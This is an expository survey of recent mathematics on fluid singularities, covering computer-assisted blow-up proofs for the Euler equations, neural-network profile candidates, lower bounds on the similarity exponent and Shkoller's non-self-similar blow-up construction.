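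The same reasoning gives a general test. Let ε be a bound on the residual and M a bound on how much solving the linearised equation magnifies an error. Let the remaining terms be at most C times the square of the correction. The fixed-point argument works if

4M²Cε < 1

For x² = 2, the left side is about 0.0003. The equation e^(−x) = 0 has no solution, and it fails the test at every x. Its residual is e^(−x), M is e^x, and C is at least e^(−x)/2, so the left side is at least 2 even where the residual is 10⁻¹³.

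For a fluid, the unknown is a function rather than a number, so a bound on M must cover infinitely many possible errors. A recent example is the second part of *On the non-uniqueness of solutions of the axi-symmetric swirl-free Navier-Stokes equations*, in which Cadiot, Ionescu and colleagues (2026) proved that two different Navier-Stokes flows can have the same starting velocity if that velocity is not smooth. Their proof uses a self-similar profile that spreads out with time instead of shrinking, so it does not concern blow-up.

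Cadiot and colleagues bounded the residual by 6 × 10⁻¹², M by 164 and C by 0.08, and concluded that an exact profile lies within 10⁻⁹ of the computed one. The left side of the test is then about 5 × 10⁻⁸. With the same M and C, even a residual of 10⁻⁴ would have passed. Bounding M was harder because the usual energy estimate fails for some disturbances. They added 26 terms to compensate for these disturbances, and found an approximate solution of the linearised equation for each term.

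### Chen and Hou's proof of blow-up beside a wall

Jiajie Chen and Thomas Hou proved the blow-up that Luo and Hou had simulated in a cylinder. They showed that a frictionless fluid inside a cylinder can start with a smooth flow of finite energy and become singular in a finite time. The analysis in Chen and Hou (2022), *Stable nearly self-similar blowup of the 2D Boussinesq and 3D Euler equations*, reduced the problem to a finite list of inequalities. Chen and Hou (2023) verified those inequalities by computer in a second part, subtitled *Rigorous Numerics*. The work appeared in print in 2025.

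Their proof does not produce an exact profile. Instead they rescale space and time continuously as the flow evolves, which turns the approach to the singularity into a flow that runs for ever. Near an exact profile the rescaled flow would stand still. Near an approximate one it drifts, and Chen and Hou had to show that it never drifts far. If E measures the distance from the approximate profile and s is the rescaled time, their estimates have the form

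dE/ds ≤ −μE + CE² + ε

Here μ is the rate at which disturbances die out, C measures how strongly they reinforce one another, and ε bounds the residual. If 4Cε < μ², the right side is negative at E = 2ε/μ, so a distance E that starts below this value stays below it. This condition is the test from the previous section with M = 1/μ. For example, with μ = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, E stays below 0.02 if it starts there. With ε = 0.03, the right side is positive for every E, and the estimate gives no bound on E.

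In Chen and Hou's theorem, the measure of distance stays below 5 × 10⁻⁶, which keeps the rescaled vorticity within 0.001 of the profile. Undoing the rescaling shows that the vorticity grows like 1/(T − t).

The damping comes from the rescaling. Close to the singular point, fluid moves inwards along the wall at a speed of about 2.53 times its distance from that point, while the rescaling carries everything outwards at 3.01 times the distance. The net motion carries disturbances outwards at about 0.47 times the distance. Chen and Hou measure errors with weights that become very large near the point, in some places growing like 1/|x|³. With that weight, a disturbance that drifts from distance 1 to distance 2 counts an eighth as much.

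This mechanism does not control the effect of distant vorticity on the local velocity, and that effect is not small. Chen and Hou proved sharp bounds on its most singular part with ideas from optimal transport, the theory of how to move material most efficiently. They approximated most of the rest using fewer than 50 fixed patterns. For each pattern, the computer followed an approximate solution of the linearised equations through rescaled time and bounded its error. The inequalities fail if either the sharp bounds or the patterns are removed.

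To find the profile, they simulated the rescaled Boussinesq equations with conventional numerical methods until the flow almost stopped changing. They stored it as piecewise polynomials extending to a distance of about 10¹⁵, with explicit formulas for the tail. The unweighted residual near the singular point is below 2 × 10⁻¹². The exponent is 2.9206, which matches the neural-network value to four decimals.

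Chen and Hou then used a computer to bound the residual and the integrals in the velocity estimates, running part of the computation on a cluster at the California Institute of Technology. They used interval arithmetic to bound the rounding errors, and formulas from numerical analysis to bound the errors that come from replacing a continuous fluid with a grid. They extended the proof from the Boussinesq equations to the Euler equations by keeping the flow close to the wall, where the extra terms are small enough to absorb into the estimates.

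They think it would be "quite difficult" to prove a stable blow-up from smooth data without a computer. But a follow-up to their work, *Analytic finite-rank corrections for singularly weighted estimates in a computer-assisted proof* (2026), identifies the fundamental difficulty as connecting the numerical profile to a stability theory, rather than computing the profile. Using a neural network to find profiles faster does not remove that difficulty.

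### What an unstable profile requires

Chen and Hou's computed profile has infinite energy and only a limited number of derivatives, so it could not itself serve as the starting flow. But because the profile is stable, every sufficiently close flow with the same symmetry also blows up. They could therefore cut off the profile's tail and smooth the result, as long as the new flow stayed close enough to the profile.

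An unstable profile lacks this freedom, because some disturbances grow. Suppose there is one such disturbance, with size a, and that

da/ds = a + e

where e is an error no larger than 0.01. If a starts at 0.02, it grows for ever, and if it starts at −0.02, it falls for ever. Now move the starting value gradually from one to the other. A very small change in the start cannot turn an escape upwards into an escape downwards, so somewhere between them there is a starting value from which a never escapes.

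When a profile has several growing disturbances, the mathematician needs one adjustment to the starting flow for each, and a topological theorem replaces the argument about moving from one value to another. The third unstable Boussinesq profile that Wang and colleagues found would need at least three adjustments. Such a proof shows that the right starting flow exists but does not give its exact values.

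All other disturbances must still die out. A proof based on an approximate profile also requires explicit values for the constants, and Chen and Hou note that the usual methods for unstable profiles do not provide them. An exact profile has zero residual, so the condition 4Cε < μ² holds for any finite C, and the proof only has to show that C is finite.

### Chen's route from one dimension to three

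In May 2026 Chen obtained exact profiles for the Euler equations in unbounded space. They describe axisymmetric flow without swirl, which cannot blow up from smooth data, so the vorticity must be rough at the axis. Near the axis it is proportional to r^α, where r is the distance from the axis. Other mathematicians had ruled out blow-up for compactly supported vorticity of this class when α is at least 1/3, while Elgindi's construction worked only for very small α. Chen's result covers every α below 1/3. Shkoller reached the same range independently by a different method.

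Chen (2026) uses a computer only in the first of his two papers, *Asymptotically self-similar blowup for 3D incompressible Euler with C^{1,1/3−} velocity I*, which studies a one-dimensional model of the vorticity along the axis with α = 1/3. He first worked out by hand that the profile must behave like −6/x^(1/3) far from the origin, and built this tail into a numerical approximation. He then wrote the equation for the correction to this approximation as a fixed-point problem.

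The computer verified that the fixed-point map sends a small ball of functions into itself by bounding fewer than 200 explicit integrals. It takes about half an hour to prepare a matrix and then less than three minutes to run the check. Chen proved by hand that the map is continuous and compact. Juliusz Schauder's fixed-point theorem then guarantees at least one fixed point, but not that it is unique. An exact, smooth one-dimensional profile therefore lies close to the numerical one.

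This profile has an infinite similarity exponent, so it does not itself describe a blow-up. Chen used it as a limit and proved by hand that lowering α slightly below 1/3 changes it into a profile with a finite exponent. The second paper, *Asymptotically self-similar blowup for 3D incompressible Euler with C^{1,1/3−} velocity II* (Chen, 2026), extends these profiles to three dimensions without a computer.

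The exponent γ is approximately 8/9 divided by the gap between α and 1/3, so a gap of 0.01 gives a γ of about 89. When γ is this large, the rescaled flow away from the axis is much stronger than the flow along it, and the vorticity divided by r^α hardly depends on r. The one-dimensional profile multiplied by r^α therefore almost solves the three-dimensional equations, and another fixed-point argument supplies the correction. Blow-up for smaller α follows because any flow in the class with larger α also belongs to the rougher class with smaller α.

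Because the three-dimensional profiles may be unstable, Chen builds the starting flow from two parts. He can choose one freely within a range, and a fixed-point argument determines the other from a finite-dimensional family so that no growing disturbance dominates the flow.

In these papers a person chose the model, derived the tail and found how to extend the result to three dimensions, and a computer checked a single function of one variable. Chen and Hou relied on the computer much more because their profile was only approximate and every constant in the stability argument needed a numerical bound. The amount of computation depends heavily on how far human analysis has first reduced the problem. But Chen's reduction works only for flows that are rough at the axis, and the prize problem requires a smooth starting flow.

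### The status of the neural-network candidates

No one has yet proved that a true solution lies near a neural-network candidate for a fluid blow-up. In November 2026 Cadiot and colleagues listed the main computer-assisted proofs of fluid singularities, including Chen and Hou's, and noted that all use classical numerical methods. They described neural networks as another promising approach.

The Luo-Hou blow-up comes closest. Wang and colleagues write that a neural network first found its profile and that Chen and Hou then proved it rigorously. The proof supports the network's result, since both groups studied the same blow-up and obtained the same exponent. But Chen and Hou certified their own approximation, not the network's, and proved only that a singular flow stays close to it. They say constructing an exact smooth profile is still an open problem.

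Ganeshram and colleagues have not yet proved that their profile for the Euler equations without walls is stable. Chen and Hou relied on an outward flow, which this profile lacks at two points, one on the axis and one away from it. The rescaled flow is stationary at both points, so it cannot sweep disturbances away from them. The team used numerical optimisation to choose weights that give damping through most of the region, and proposes to treat the two points separately.

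A companion paper by the same team, *Stability Framework for the Singularity of the Euler Equations on ℝ³* (2026), sets out the numerical conditions that such a proof must verify. The profile's fairly large worst-case residual may make these conditions hard to verify, because a larger residual requires stronger damping.

Shavit and colleagues went further in certifying a residual, though for a water wave that travels without changing shape, not a blow-up. They converted a network's approximate wave into an explicit formula and proved that the formula's residual is close to the rounding limit everywhere, including between grid points. They did not prove that an exact wave lies nearby, which would require a separate argument.

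Proofs built from numerical candidates exist for ordinary differential equations, whose unknown depends on a single variable. In *Learn and Verify* (2026), neural networks propose lower and upper bounds on the solution, and interval arithmetic checks the inequalities that guarantee the true solution lies between them. This method relies on an ordering of solutions that the Euler equations lack, so a proof for a fluid still needs a bound on how errors grow.

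## The theorem that limits the route from Euler to Navier-Stokes

Even a complete proof of a smooth Euler blow-up would not settle the prize problem, which concerns a fluid with friction. The mathematicians behind the neural-network searches hoped to add friction afterwards, as a correction too weak to stop the blow-up. Friction is that weak only if the similarity exponent γ is small enough. In February 2026 Constantin and colleagues proved that γ is never small enough for a smooth, axisymmetric Euler profile in unbounded space.

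### Why the dividing line is 1/2

In a self-similar blow-up, the vorticity is proportional to 1/(T − t), where T − t is the time left, and the size of the pattern is proportional to (T − t)^γ. The rate of change of the vorticity is then proportional to 1/(T − t)², and so are advection and vortex stretching. Friction adds the term νΔω to the vorticity equation. The Laplacian Δ takes two derivatives in space, and each derivative divides by the size of the pattern, so this term is proportional to ν/(T − t)^(1+2γ). Relative to the other terms, friction has the strength

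ν(T − t)^(1−2γ)

If ν is 1 and the time left is 10⁻⁶, the relative strength of friction is about 0.06 for γ = 0.4 and about 16 for γ = 0.6. With 10⁻¹² left, the values are 0.004 and 250. Friction fades as the blow-up approaches if γ is below 1/2, and its relative strength stays constant if γ is exactly 1/2. If γ is above 1/2, friction eventually outweighs everything else, however small the viscosity, because the pattern shrinks quickly and friction acts most strongly on small patterns. The Luo-Hou blow-up beside a wall has γ = 2.92, far above 1/2, so with 10⁻⁶ left the relative strength of friction would be about 10²⁹.

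The value γ = 1/2 is also special in the Euler equations, even though they have no viscosity. Circulation has units of speed times length, as viscosity does. In a self-similar flow, the circulation around a loop that kept its place in the pattern would therefore be proportional to (T − t)^(2γ−1). But without friction, the circulation around a loop that moves with the fluid stays constant. Both can be true only if γ is 1/2 or the circulation is zero.

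Most loops do not stay at the same place in the pattern, because fluid moves through it as it shrinks. Constantin and colleagues found one case where the argument works without changes. In that case, an axisymmetric profile with two continuous derivatives contains a ring around the axis that contracts exactly as fast as the pattern does. If the fluid on that ring has any swirl, γ must equal 1/2.

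### The precedent in compressible fluids

The plan of adding friction afterwards had already worked for gases. Merle, Raphaël and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the implosion of a three dimensional compressible fluid* that both the compressible Euler and the compressible Navier-Stokes equations can break down when a gas collapses towards a point. The starting flow is smooth and localised, and its density is nowhere zero, so the breakdown does not come from a vacuum or a jump in the starting data.

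They began with self-similar implosions of the frictionless gas, with γ below 1/2. For these values of γ, friction fades as the gas collapses, so a viscous flow can follow the frictionless one all the way to the singularity. According to Constantin and colleagues, the proof also needed profiles that are infinitely smooth near the sonic points, where a sound wave stands still in the rescaled coordinates. Such points cause severe instabilities even when the flow is the same in every direction.

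Merle and colleagues describe their Navier-Stokes blow-ups as not self-similar, while Constantin and colleagues call them asymptotically self-similar. The two groups are referring to different scalings. The viscous gas approaches a fixed shape at the rate set by the Euler equations, which is faster than the γ = 1/2 rate at which friction would remain significant.

Constantin and colleagues name two works that advocate the same route for incompressible fluids, both from the neural-network programme. In *Asymptotic self-similar blow-up profile for three-dimensional axisymmetric Euler equations using neural networks*, the four researchers who computed the Luo-Hou profile called unstable Euler profiles a "possible strategy" for the prize problem, citing the strategy's success for compressible fluids and for the Burgers equation with friction. Two of them, Buckmaster and Gómez-Serrano, had helped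 to construct smooth implosions of a compressible gas. The other work is the 2025 preprint of Wang and colleagues, which sets out a plan for a sequence of ever more unstable profiles.

Both works rely on an analogy with gases and simpler models, where the more unstable profiles have smaller exponents, so some of them may fall below the threshold. The exponents of profiles beside a wall appear to level off near 2, so the plan depended on finding a different family, in a fluid without walls, with γ below 1/2.

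### What the February paper proves

The paper contains four bounds on γ, all for unbounded space and without an external force.

| Equations | Main assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Euler | Finite kinetic energy, and a vorticity gradient that grows no faster than 1/(T − t)^(1+γ) | γ ≥ 2/5 |
| Euler | Self-similar profile with two continuous derivatives that decays at the natural rate and has the local outgoing property | γ ≥ 1/2 |
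| Euler | Axisymmetric self-similar profile with two continuous derivatives that decays at the natural rate | γ ≥ 1/2 |
| Navier-Stokes | Approximately self-similar vorticity in a shrinking region, and sufficiently mild vorticity outside it | γ ≤ 1/2 |

**Finite energy.** The value 2/5 comes from conservation of energy. The core of the pattern has a volume proportional to (T − t)^(3γ) and a speed proportional to (T − t)^(γ−1), so its kinetic energy is proportional to (T − t)^(5γ−2). This exponent is negative when γ is less than 2/5. If γ were 0.3, for example, the energy would grow like 1/√(T − t), which is impossible because a smooth Euler flow conserves its energy.

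The theorem makes this precise without assuming that a profile exists. The rate of vortex stretching at a point depends on vorticity everywhere, so the proof splits the rate into contributions from inside and outside a ball of radius R around that point. The gradient of the vorticity limits the inner contribution to a multiple of R/(T − t)^(1+γ), and the conserved energy limits the outer one to a multiple of 1/R^(5/2). Choosing R to minimize the sum of these bounds limits the total to a multiple of 1/(T − t)^(5(1+γ)/7). If γ is below 2/5, this power is less than 1, so the integral of the stretching rate up to time T is finite. The flow then stays smooth by the Beale-Kato-Majda criterion.

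A finite-energy Euler blow-up that friction could not stop would therefore need an exponent between 2/5 and 1/2. The remaining Euler results show how much of that range is empty.

In the rescaled coordinates, magnification carries fluid outwards at γ times its distance from the centre, while the profile's own velocity U may carry it in or out. These two velocities cancel at a stagnation point. The local outgoing property requires that there are finitely many stagnation points and that no fluid close to one moves towards it.

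The link to 1/2 is easiest to see at a stagnation point where the vorticity is not zero. The rescaled vorticity there does not change, so the fluid must stretch along the axis of spin at a rate of exactly 1 to balance the rescaling. Because the fluid is incompressible, the stretching rates in three perpendicular directions add up to zero. The other two rates therefore add up to −1, so at least one of them is −1/2 or lower. In that direction, the flow draws fluid in at a speed of at least half its distance from the point, while magnification pushes it out at γ times that distance. The net motion therefore points inwards if γ is less than 1/2. This argument does not apply to a gas, because its three rates need not add up to zero.

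If the vorticity vanishes at every stagnation point, Constantin and colleagues use the Bernoulli function, a combination of pressure and speed that falls steadily along the path of every moving particle when γ is below 1/2. A particle followed backwards in time must therefore settle near a stagnation point, where the vorticity is nearly zero. Following the vorticity forwards again along the path shows that it is zero everywhere.

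This result does not need axisymmetry. It complicates the plan because mathematicians also rely on outward motion to prove that profiles exist and are stable. Tarek Elgindi identified a stronger form of outward motion as one of two basic assumptions for constructing an Euler profile. The profiles that existing methods handle best therefore cannot be carried over to Navier-Stokes with only a small correction.

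**The viscous bound.** The last result approaches 1/2 from the other side. A Navier-Stokes flow stays smooth up to time T if the integral

∫₀ᵀ ( ∫ |ω|² dx )² dt

is finite. In a self-similar core, the inner integral is the squared vorticity times the volume, or (T − t)^(−2+3γ), and its square is (T − t)^(−4+6γ). For γ = 0.6 this is 1/(T − t)^0.4, whose integral is finite, so there is no blow-up. For γ = 1/2 it is 1/(T − t), and the integral diverges. An approximately self-similar Navier-Stokes blow-up must therefore have γ no greater than 1/2, provided the vorticity outside the core has a finite integral of the same kind.

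### The proof for axisymmetric profiles

The axisymmetric theorem needs no assumption about stagnation points. It requires the profile to have two continuous derivatives, vanish at the centre, and decay far away at the rate that the profile equation suggests. The proof assumes that γ is below 1/2 and shows that the flow must then be zero everywhere.

The proof starts by following a particle backwards in time. The formula for an exact self-similar flow makes sense at every time before T, so the flow has an infinite past. Far from the centre of the rescaled picture, magnification is stronger than the profile's own velocity, so distant fluid always moves outwards, which means it moves inwards when followed backwards. Once a particle's backward path enters a certain ball, it cannot leave, so the particle's whole past lies in a bounded part of the picture.

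Next comes the swirl. Each particle belongs to a ring of fluid around the axis, and the ring's circulation is

2π (T − t)^(2γ−1) · r U_θ

where r is the ring's rescaled radius and U_θ is the swirl of the profile. The quantity r U_θ stays below some fixed number, because the particle's past lies in a bounded region. The power of T − t behaves differently. If γ is 0.4, it is (T − t)^(−0.2), which is about 0.06 when the time left is 10⁶ and one millionth when the time left is 10³⁰. Far enough back, the circulation was smaller than any positive number. But the circulation of a moving ring is constant, so it must be zero now. The same holds for every ring, and the profile has no swirl at all.

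The vorticity of a flow without swirl runs in circles around the axis. When such a vortex ring expands, the fluid stretches it and its vorticity grows in proportion to its radius, so vorticity divided by radius stays constant for each ring. In a self-similar flow, this quantity is (T − t)^(−1−γ) times its value in the profile, and the power again tends to zero in the distant past. The profile's value stays bounded along the backward path, even near the axis, because the velocity has two continuous derivatives, so the vorticity is zero as well.

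An incompressible flow has the same velocity everywhere if it has no vorticity and its velocity gradient tends to zero at large distances. The profile's velocity is zero at the centre, so it is zero everywhere. Any nonzero profile therefore has γ of at least 1/2.

The proof uses the assumption that γ is below 1/2 only to remove the swirl. At γ = 1/2 the circulation's time factor, a power of T − t, always equals 1, and above 1/2 it grows further back in time, so neither case leads to a contradiction. The rest of the argument works for any positive γ, so it also shows that no smooth axisymmetric profile of this kind exists without swirl, whatever its exponent.

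### How far the theorem reaches

The smoothness condition matters because rough profiles exist. In Chen's swirl-free profiles, with α just below 1/3, vorticity divided by radius behaves almost like 1/r^(2/3) near the axis, which is about 100 at r = 0.001 and infinite on the axis. The last part of the proof fails for such profiles. They still don't make the plan work, because their exponents are very large and friction would overwhelm them.

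The theorem does not cover flows against a wall, flows without a fixed profile (such as Shkoller's blow-up and the layer cascades), or flows with an external force. A force can change the circulation of a ring, so the argument that removes the swirl no longer holds. The forced singularities of autumn 2026 rely on the freedom to prescribe a force.

Without axisymmetry, even a self-similar profile is not entirely ruled out. It would need γ between 2/5 and 1/2 and would have to violate the local outgoing property, for instance by drawing fluid in towards a stagnation point. Nobody has found such a profile, and a search would have to cover three spatial dimensions instead of two.

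Howlett leaves out these conditions when he refers to "practically any blowup". His claim that friction would make the infinity finite is about viscous flows, whereas the axisymmetric theorem concerns only the Euler equations. The theorem shows that friction would not fade, which removes the reason to expect the viscous flow to follow the frictionless one. It does not show what the viscous flow would do instead, and that flow might still blow up in another way. The separate viscous bound rules out an approximately self-similar blow-up with γ above 1/2 but does not settle the case γ = 1/2.

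The mathematicians Howlett interviewed were more careful. Merle, whose work had supplied the precedent, limited his verdict to the method in its present form. Vicol told Scientific American that for axial symmetry the route "would really require a miracle", and that understanding Euler does not give you Navier-Stokes "for free". He thinks the DeepMind programme might still succeed for Euler, and the theorem does not contradict this. A lower bound on γ even helps such a search by ruling out a range of exponents.

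Ganeshram and colleagues used this when they searched at γ = 1/2. The stagnation point on the axis of their profile is almost neutral, with fluid barely moving away from it. The stretching argument predicts this if the vorticity there is nonzero, because it rules out net outward motion at γ = 1/2.

They also studied a family of modified equations in which a parameter ε sets the strength of advection, from zero at ε = 0 to its full strength in the Euler equations at ε = 1. In earlier simulations, Thomas Hou and others had found a travelling self-similar blow-up for ε up to 0.3, but not at 0.4. Using the network, they found approximate profiles for the whole range, and the exponent fell towards 1/2 as ε approached 1. This is numerical evidence that 1/2 is a natural exponent for Euler as well as a lower limit.

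However, Ganeshram and colleagues overstate the February paper's results when they describe it as essentially ruling out stable axisymmetric profiles on both sides of 1/2. The axisymmetric theorem excludes only exponents below 1/2. The paper excludes higher exponents only for a profile with a swirling ring that stays in the same place in the pattern.

### Self-similar flows with friction

At γ = 1/2 the natural question is whether the Navier-Stokes equations have self-similar blow-ups of their own, with friction included from the start. Leray proposed this in 1934. The profile equation is the one for Euler with γ = 1/2 and an additional friction term:

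U/2 + (y·∇)U/2 + (U·∇)U + ∇P − ΔU = 0, with div U = 0

Jindřich Nečas, Michael Růžička and Vladimír Šverák proved in 1996 that the only solution is zero if the cube of its speed has a finite integral over space. In 1998 Tai-Peng Tsai extended this to profiles that decay more slowly. Both proofs use a version of the Bernoulli function that obeys a maximum principle, which means it cannot peak inside the fluid.

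These results might not rule out a profile that rotates as it shrinks. *On rotated backwards self-similar solutions of the incompressible 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (Pineau and Vicol, posted July 2026) studies profiles that rotate about an axis by an angle −α log(T − t). With α = 1, the profile shrinks by a factor of about 23 in each full turn, while the time left falls by a factor of about 535. Grigori Perelman raised the question of whether such flows exist, and the conjecture named after him is that none do. The older proofs do not apply because the rotation adds terms that break the maximum principle.

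Pineau and Vicol assumed the bound

|u(x, t)| ≤ C/(|x| + √(T − t))

with x measured from the possible singularity. Mathematicians call a blow-up within a bound of this kind Type I, and a faster one Type II. For each C, Pineau and Vicol proved that the flow is zero if α is either small enough or large enough. When the rotation is slow, the flow is close to the case without rotation, for which they found a new proof that tolerates small errors. When it is fast, the profile must be nearly axisymmetric, and the rotation then has little effect on it. The middle range is still open, and its limits depend on C.

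They also ruled out blow-up within the bound for flows that repeat their shape only after shrinking by a fixed factor, provided that factor is close enough to 1. Dongho Chae and Jörg Wolf had already proved this by a less explicit argument.

Their last theorem does not require exact self-similarity. It applies to a flow that satisfies the Type I bound near a point and has bounded pressure some distance away. The flow stays smooth at that point if, at a single moment close enough to the supposed blow-up time, it is changing almost exactly as a self-similar flow would. The required accuracy depends on C. If a simulated viscous flow within this bound appeared to settle into a fixed shape at the γ = 1/2 rate, a close enough match would therefore be evidence against a singularity, although it would usually be read as evidence for one.

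### Viscous flows without a profile

The February theorem did not rule out a viscous flow that grows at a rate with γ below 1/2, where friction fades, without approaching any fixed profile. In September, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) ruled out much of this remaining case in *Regularity for axisymmetric Navier-Stokes with an Euler length*.

They consider an axisymmetric Navier-Stokes flow without external force that is smooth before time T, and a length ℓ(t) that shrinks to zero more slowly than √(T − t). They call this an Euler length, because friction becomes negligible on that scale. A simple example is ℓ = (T − t)^γ with γ below 1/2. The length must also never increase, and it must not shrink too abruptly. The theorem then assumes that, near the point in question,

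|u| ≤ C ℓ/(T − t) and |∇²u| ≤ C/((T − t) ℓ)

where ∇²u stands for the second derivatives of the velocity. Under these bounds the flow has no singularity at that point. With γ = 0.4 and 10⁻⁶ left, they allow speeds up to about 4,000 times C, while a Type I bound with the same constant allows only 1,000 times C. Other mathematicians had already excluded Type I blow-up for axisymmetric flows. The new theorem therefore covers faster growth, as long as the flow has no structure much finer than ℓ.

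The proof adapts the two steps of the February argument. Friction can change the circulation of a ring, but a maximum principle keeps the circulation bounded near the possible singularity. Magnifying the flow on the scale ℓ multiplies the circulation by (T − t)/ℓ², which tends to zero, so the swirl disappears from the limit. Constantin and colleagues then follow vorticity divided by radius backwards in time, as before, and find that the vorticity of the limit vanishes too. This shows that the velocity gradient, leaving aside the swirl, grows more slowly than 1/(T − t). Together with a separate estimate, this implies that the flow stays smooth.

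The same paper strengthens the February theorem by no longer requiring the profile to have two continuous derivatives or a specific rate of decay. The theorem now requires only that the velocity is continuous and grows more slowly than distance, that the part of the vorticity circling the axis varies continuously at a controlled rate, and that this part divided by radius is bounded in every finite region. Chen's rough profiles still fail the last condition.

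Constantin and colleagues wrote the February paper without AI. For the September paper, they first wrote an eight-page sketch containing the whole proof, whose core idea came from the February paper. They then used publicly available versions of Claude and ChatGPT to fill in routine lemmas, search the literature, draw a figure and polish the text, and checked the results themselves.

The September theorem restricts how an axisymmetric Navier-Stokes singularity can be built from an Euler one. After rescaling by a power law with γ below 1/2, the viscous flow cannot keep both its velocity and its second derivatives bounded throughout a fixed region around the singularity. Whatever profile the flow approaches, its rescaled velocity must grow without bound or it must develop ever finer structure. Constantin and colleagues do not know how to prove the same without axisymmetry when γ is between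 2/5 and 1/2. The proof needs a bounded quantity that scales like viscosity. Circulation around the axis is such a quantity for axisymmetric flows, but they know of no counterpart for general three-dimensional flows.

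## Shkoller's construction of a blow-up that is not self-similar

The February theorem concerns flows that keep one fixed profile. In March 2026 Steve Shkoller posted a proof of blow-up for an Euler flow without one. The flow is axisymmetric, fills unbounded space and has no swirl. Smooth flow of this kind never blows up, so the starting velocity has to be rough at the axis, but it was not known how rough it had to be.

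### Rough flow without swirl

As in the proof of the February theorem, each ring of fluid in a swirl-free flow keeps its ratio of vorticity to radius. This ratio is bounded if the flow is smooth, but in class C^{1,α} the vorticity near the axis can be proportional to r^α, where r is the radius. The ratio is then proportional to r^(α−1), which becomes infinite at the axis, so rings that start close to the axis can reach a high vorticity by expanding. For example, if α is 0.2 and the vorticity starts out equal to r^α, a ring that grows from radius 0.001 to radius 1 ends with a vorticity of about 250. It would end with a vorticity of 1 if the vorticity started out equal to r, as it can in a smooth flow.

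Tarek Elgindi's proof of blow-up for such flows, published in 2021, works only for α below some small constant. In that range, as Chen explains, several changes of variables reduce the Euler equations to dx/dt = x², with an error proportional to α. As α increases, the neglected effects become as strong as the growth, and the method fails.

Other mathematicians worked from the opposite side. Xavier Saint-Raymond and Raphaël Danchin proved that finite-energy flows of this kind never blow up if α is greater than 1/3, and Feng Shao, Dongyi Wei and Zhifei Zhang added the case α = 1/3. The number comes from the cube of the ratio of vorticity to radius. Each ring keeps both its ratio and its volume, so the integral of the cube over the whole fluid never changes. Near the axis the cube is r^(3α−3), and a thin shell at radius r has a volume proportional to r, so the integral behaves like

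∫₀ r^(3α−2) dr

This is finite only if α is greater than 1/3. Danchin used a slightly stronger condition, which limits how fast any ring can expand and gives the same range of α.

That left open the values of α between Elgindi's small constant and 1/3. *Self-Similar Blow-Up Solutions of d-Dimensional Incompressible Euler Equations* (Shao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) quotes an earlier conjecture that blow-up occurs for all of them. Simulations by Thomas Hou and a colleague supported the conjecture, showing apparent self-similar singularities for α up to 0.3, but the two could not get close to 1/3.

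### Shkoller's theorem

Shkoller (2026) closed the gap in *Incompressible Euler Blowup Below the C^{1,1/3} Threshold*. His starting flow has finite energy and an explicit formula. If ρ is the distance from the origin and σ the angle from the axis, the vorticity above the middle plane is

ω = −Γ ρ^α (1 + ρ²)^(−k/2) (sin σ)^α Υ(σ)

and below the plane it has the opposite sign. The constant Γ sets the strength, and k makes the vorticity fall off fast enough to keep the energy finite. The factor Υ equals 1 near the axis and drops to 0 before the middle plane. Close to the origin and the axis, the formula is simply −Γ r^α.

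The flow resembles two smoke rings travelling head-on towards each other. Fluid approaches the middle plane along the axis from both sides and flows out sideways. The singularity forms at the centre, a stagnation point where the velocity is always zero. The maximum vorticity and the rate of compression at the centre both grow like 1/(T − t), up to constant factors.

A second theorem shows that the blow-up still occurs if the angular part of the formula for the starting flow is multiplied by 1 + h(σ), for any sufficiently small h that vanishes at the axis. These flows are all still axisymmetric, free of swirl and antisymmetric about the middle plane, so the theorem does not cover disturbances that break the symmetry.

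Both theorems assume a condition that Shkoller calls pressure-subcriticality, an inequality on α and k which ensures that pressure cannot cancel the compression. His abstract states the blow-up for every α between 0 and 1/3, and his introduction describes the pressure analysis as covering that whole range, but the theorems still assume the inequality.

### The clock, the driver and the replacement of fluid

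Shkoller reduces the collapse to two quantities at the stagnation point. The first is the clock, J, which is the starting radius of a tiny ring of fluid around the axis divided by the ring's current radius. J starts at 1 and falls as the ring expands. Because the fluid is incompressible, a small cylinder that becomes 1/J times as wide becomes J² times as tall. At J = 0.1, the cylinder is ten times its starting width and a hundredth of its starting height. The flow breaks down when J reaches zero.

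The second quantity is the driver, the axial strain. Let D be its size, so that fluid at a small height z above the middle plane moves down at speed Dz. This compression along the axis makes the fluid spread in the other two directions, at half the rate in each, and therefore

dJ/dt = −½ D J

The driver depends on vorticity throughout the fluid, but as J falls, the fluid within about J² of the centre comes to dominate. The fluid in this region keeps changing. At J = 0.1, the region's size is about 0.01. Fluid now at height 0.01 and radius 0.01 started at height 1 and radius 0.001, since the flow has made heights a hundred times smaller and radii ten times larger. By the time J is 0.05, that fluid has moved outwards and lies close to the middle plane, and the fluid that replaced it started at a radius of about 0.0001. In general, the fluid that produces the strain started at a radius of about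 J³.

The incoming fluid starts with less vorticity than the fluid it replaces. Fluid that started at radius J³ had a vorticity of only about J^(3α), a loss Shkoller calls "drift-induced depletion". On its way to the active region, each ring expands by a factor of 1/J, which multiplies its vorticity by the same factor. Together, these effects multiply the vorticity in the active region by about J^(3α−1). At J = 0.1 and α = 0.2, the incoming fluid started with about a quarter of the vorticity of the fluid it replaced and gained a factor of ten, so the vorticity in the active region has grown about 2.5-fold. At the same J with α = 0.4, it has fallen to about 0.6 of its original value.

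The driver follows the vorticity of the active region, so D is also proportional to J^(3α−1). In suitable units, the equation for the clock becomes

dJ/dt = −J^(3α), with J(0) = 1

For α = 0.2, dividing by J^0.6 and integrating gives J^0.4 = 1 − 0.4t, which reaches zero at t = 2.5. For α = 0.3, the same steps give J^0.1 = 1 − 0.1t, and the collapse comes at t = 10. At α = 1/3, the equation is dJ/dt = −J, and its solution e^(−t) approaches zero but never reaches it.

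| α | J(t) | J at t = 2 | Time of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (1 − 0.4t)^2.5 | 0.018 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | (1 − 0.1t)^10 | 0.107 | 10 |
| 1/3 | e^(−t) | 0.135 | Never |
| 1 (smooth flow) | 1/√(1 + 2t) | 0.447 | Never |

Below the threshold, the collapse time is 1/(1 − 3α). At t = 2 the flows with α = 0.3 and α = 1/3 look much alike, although only the first will break down, at t = 10. This is one reason simulations near the threshold are hard to interpret.

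Theodore Drivas and Elgindi had already found the exponent 1/3 in a formal model, where it is the value at which the drift of fluid away from the axis balances the growth. Shkoller acknowledges this and presents his work as realising the same balance in the Euler equations themselves.

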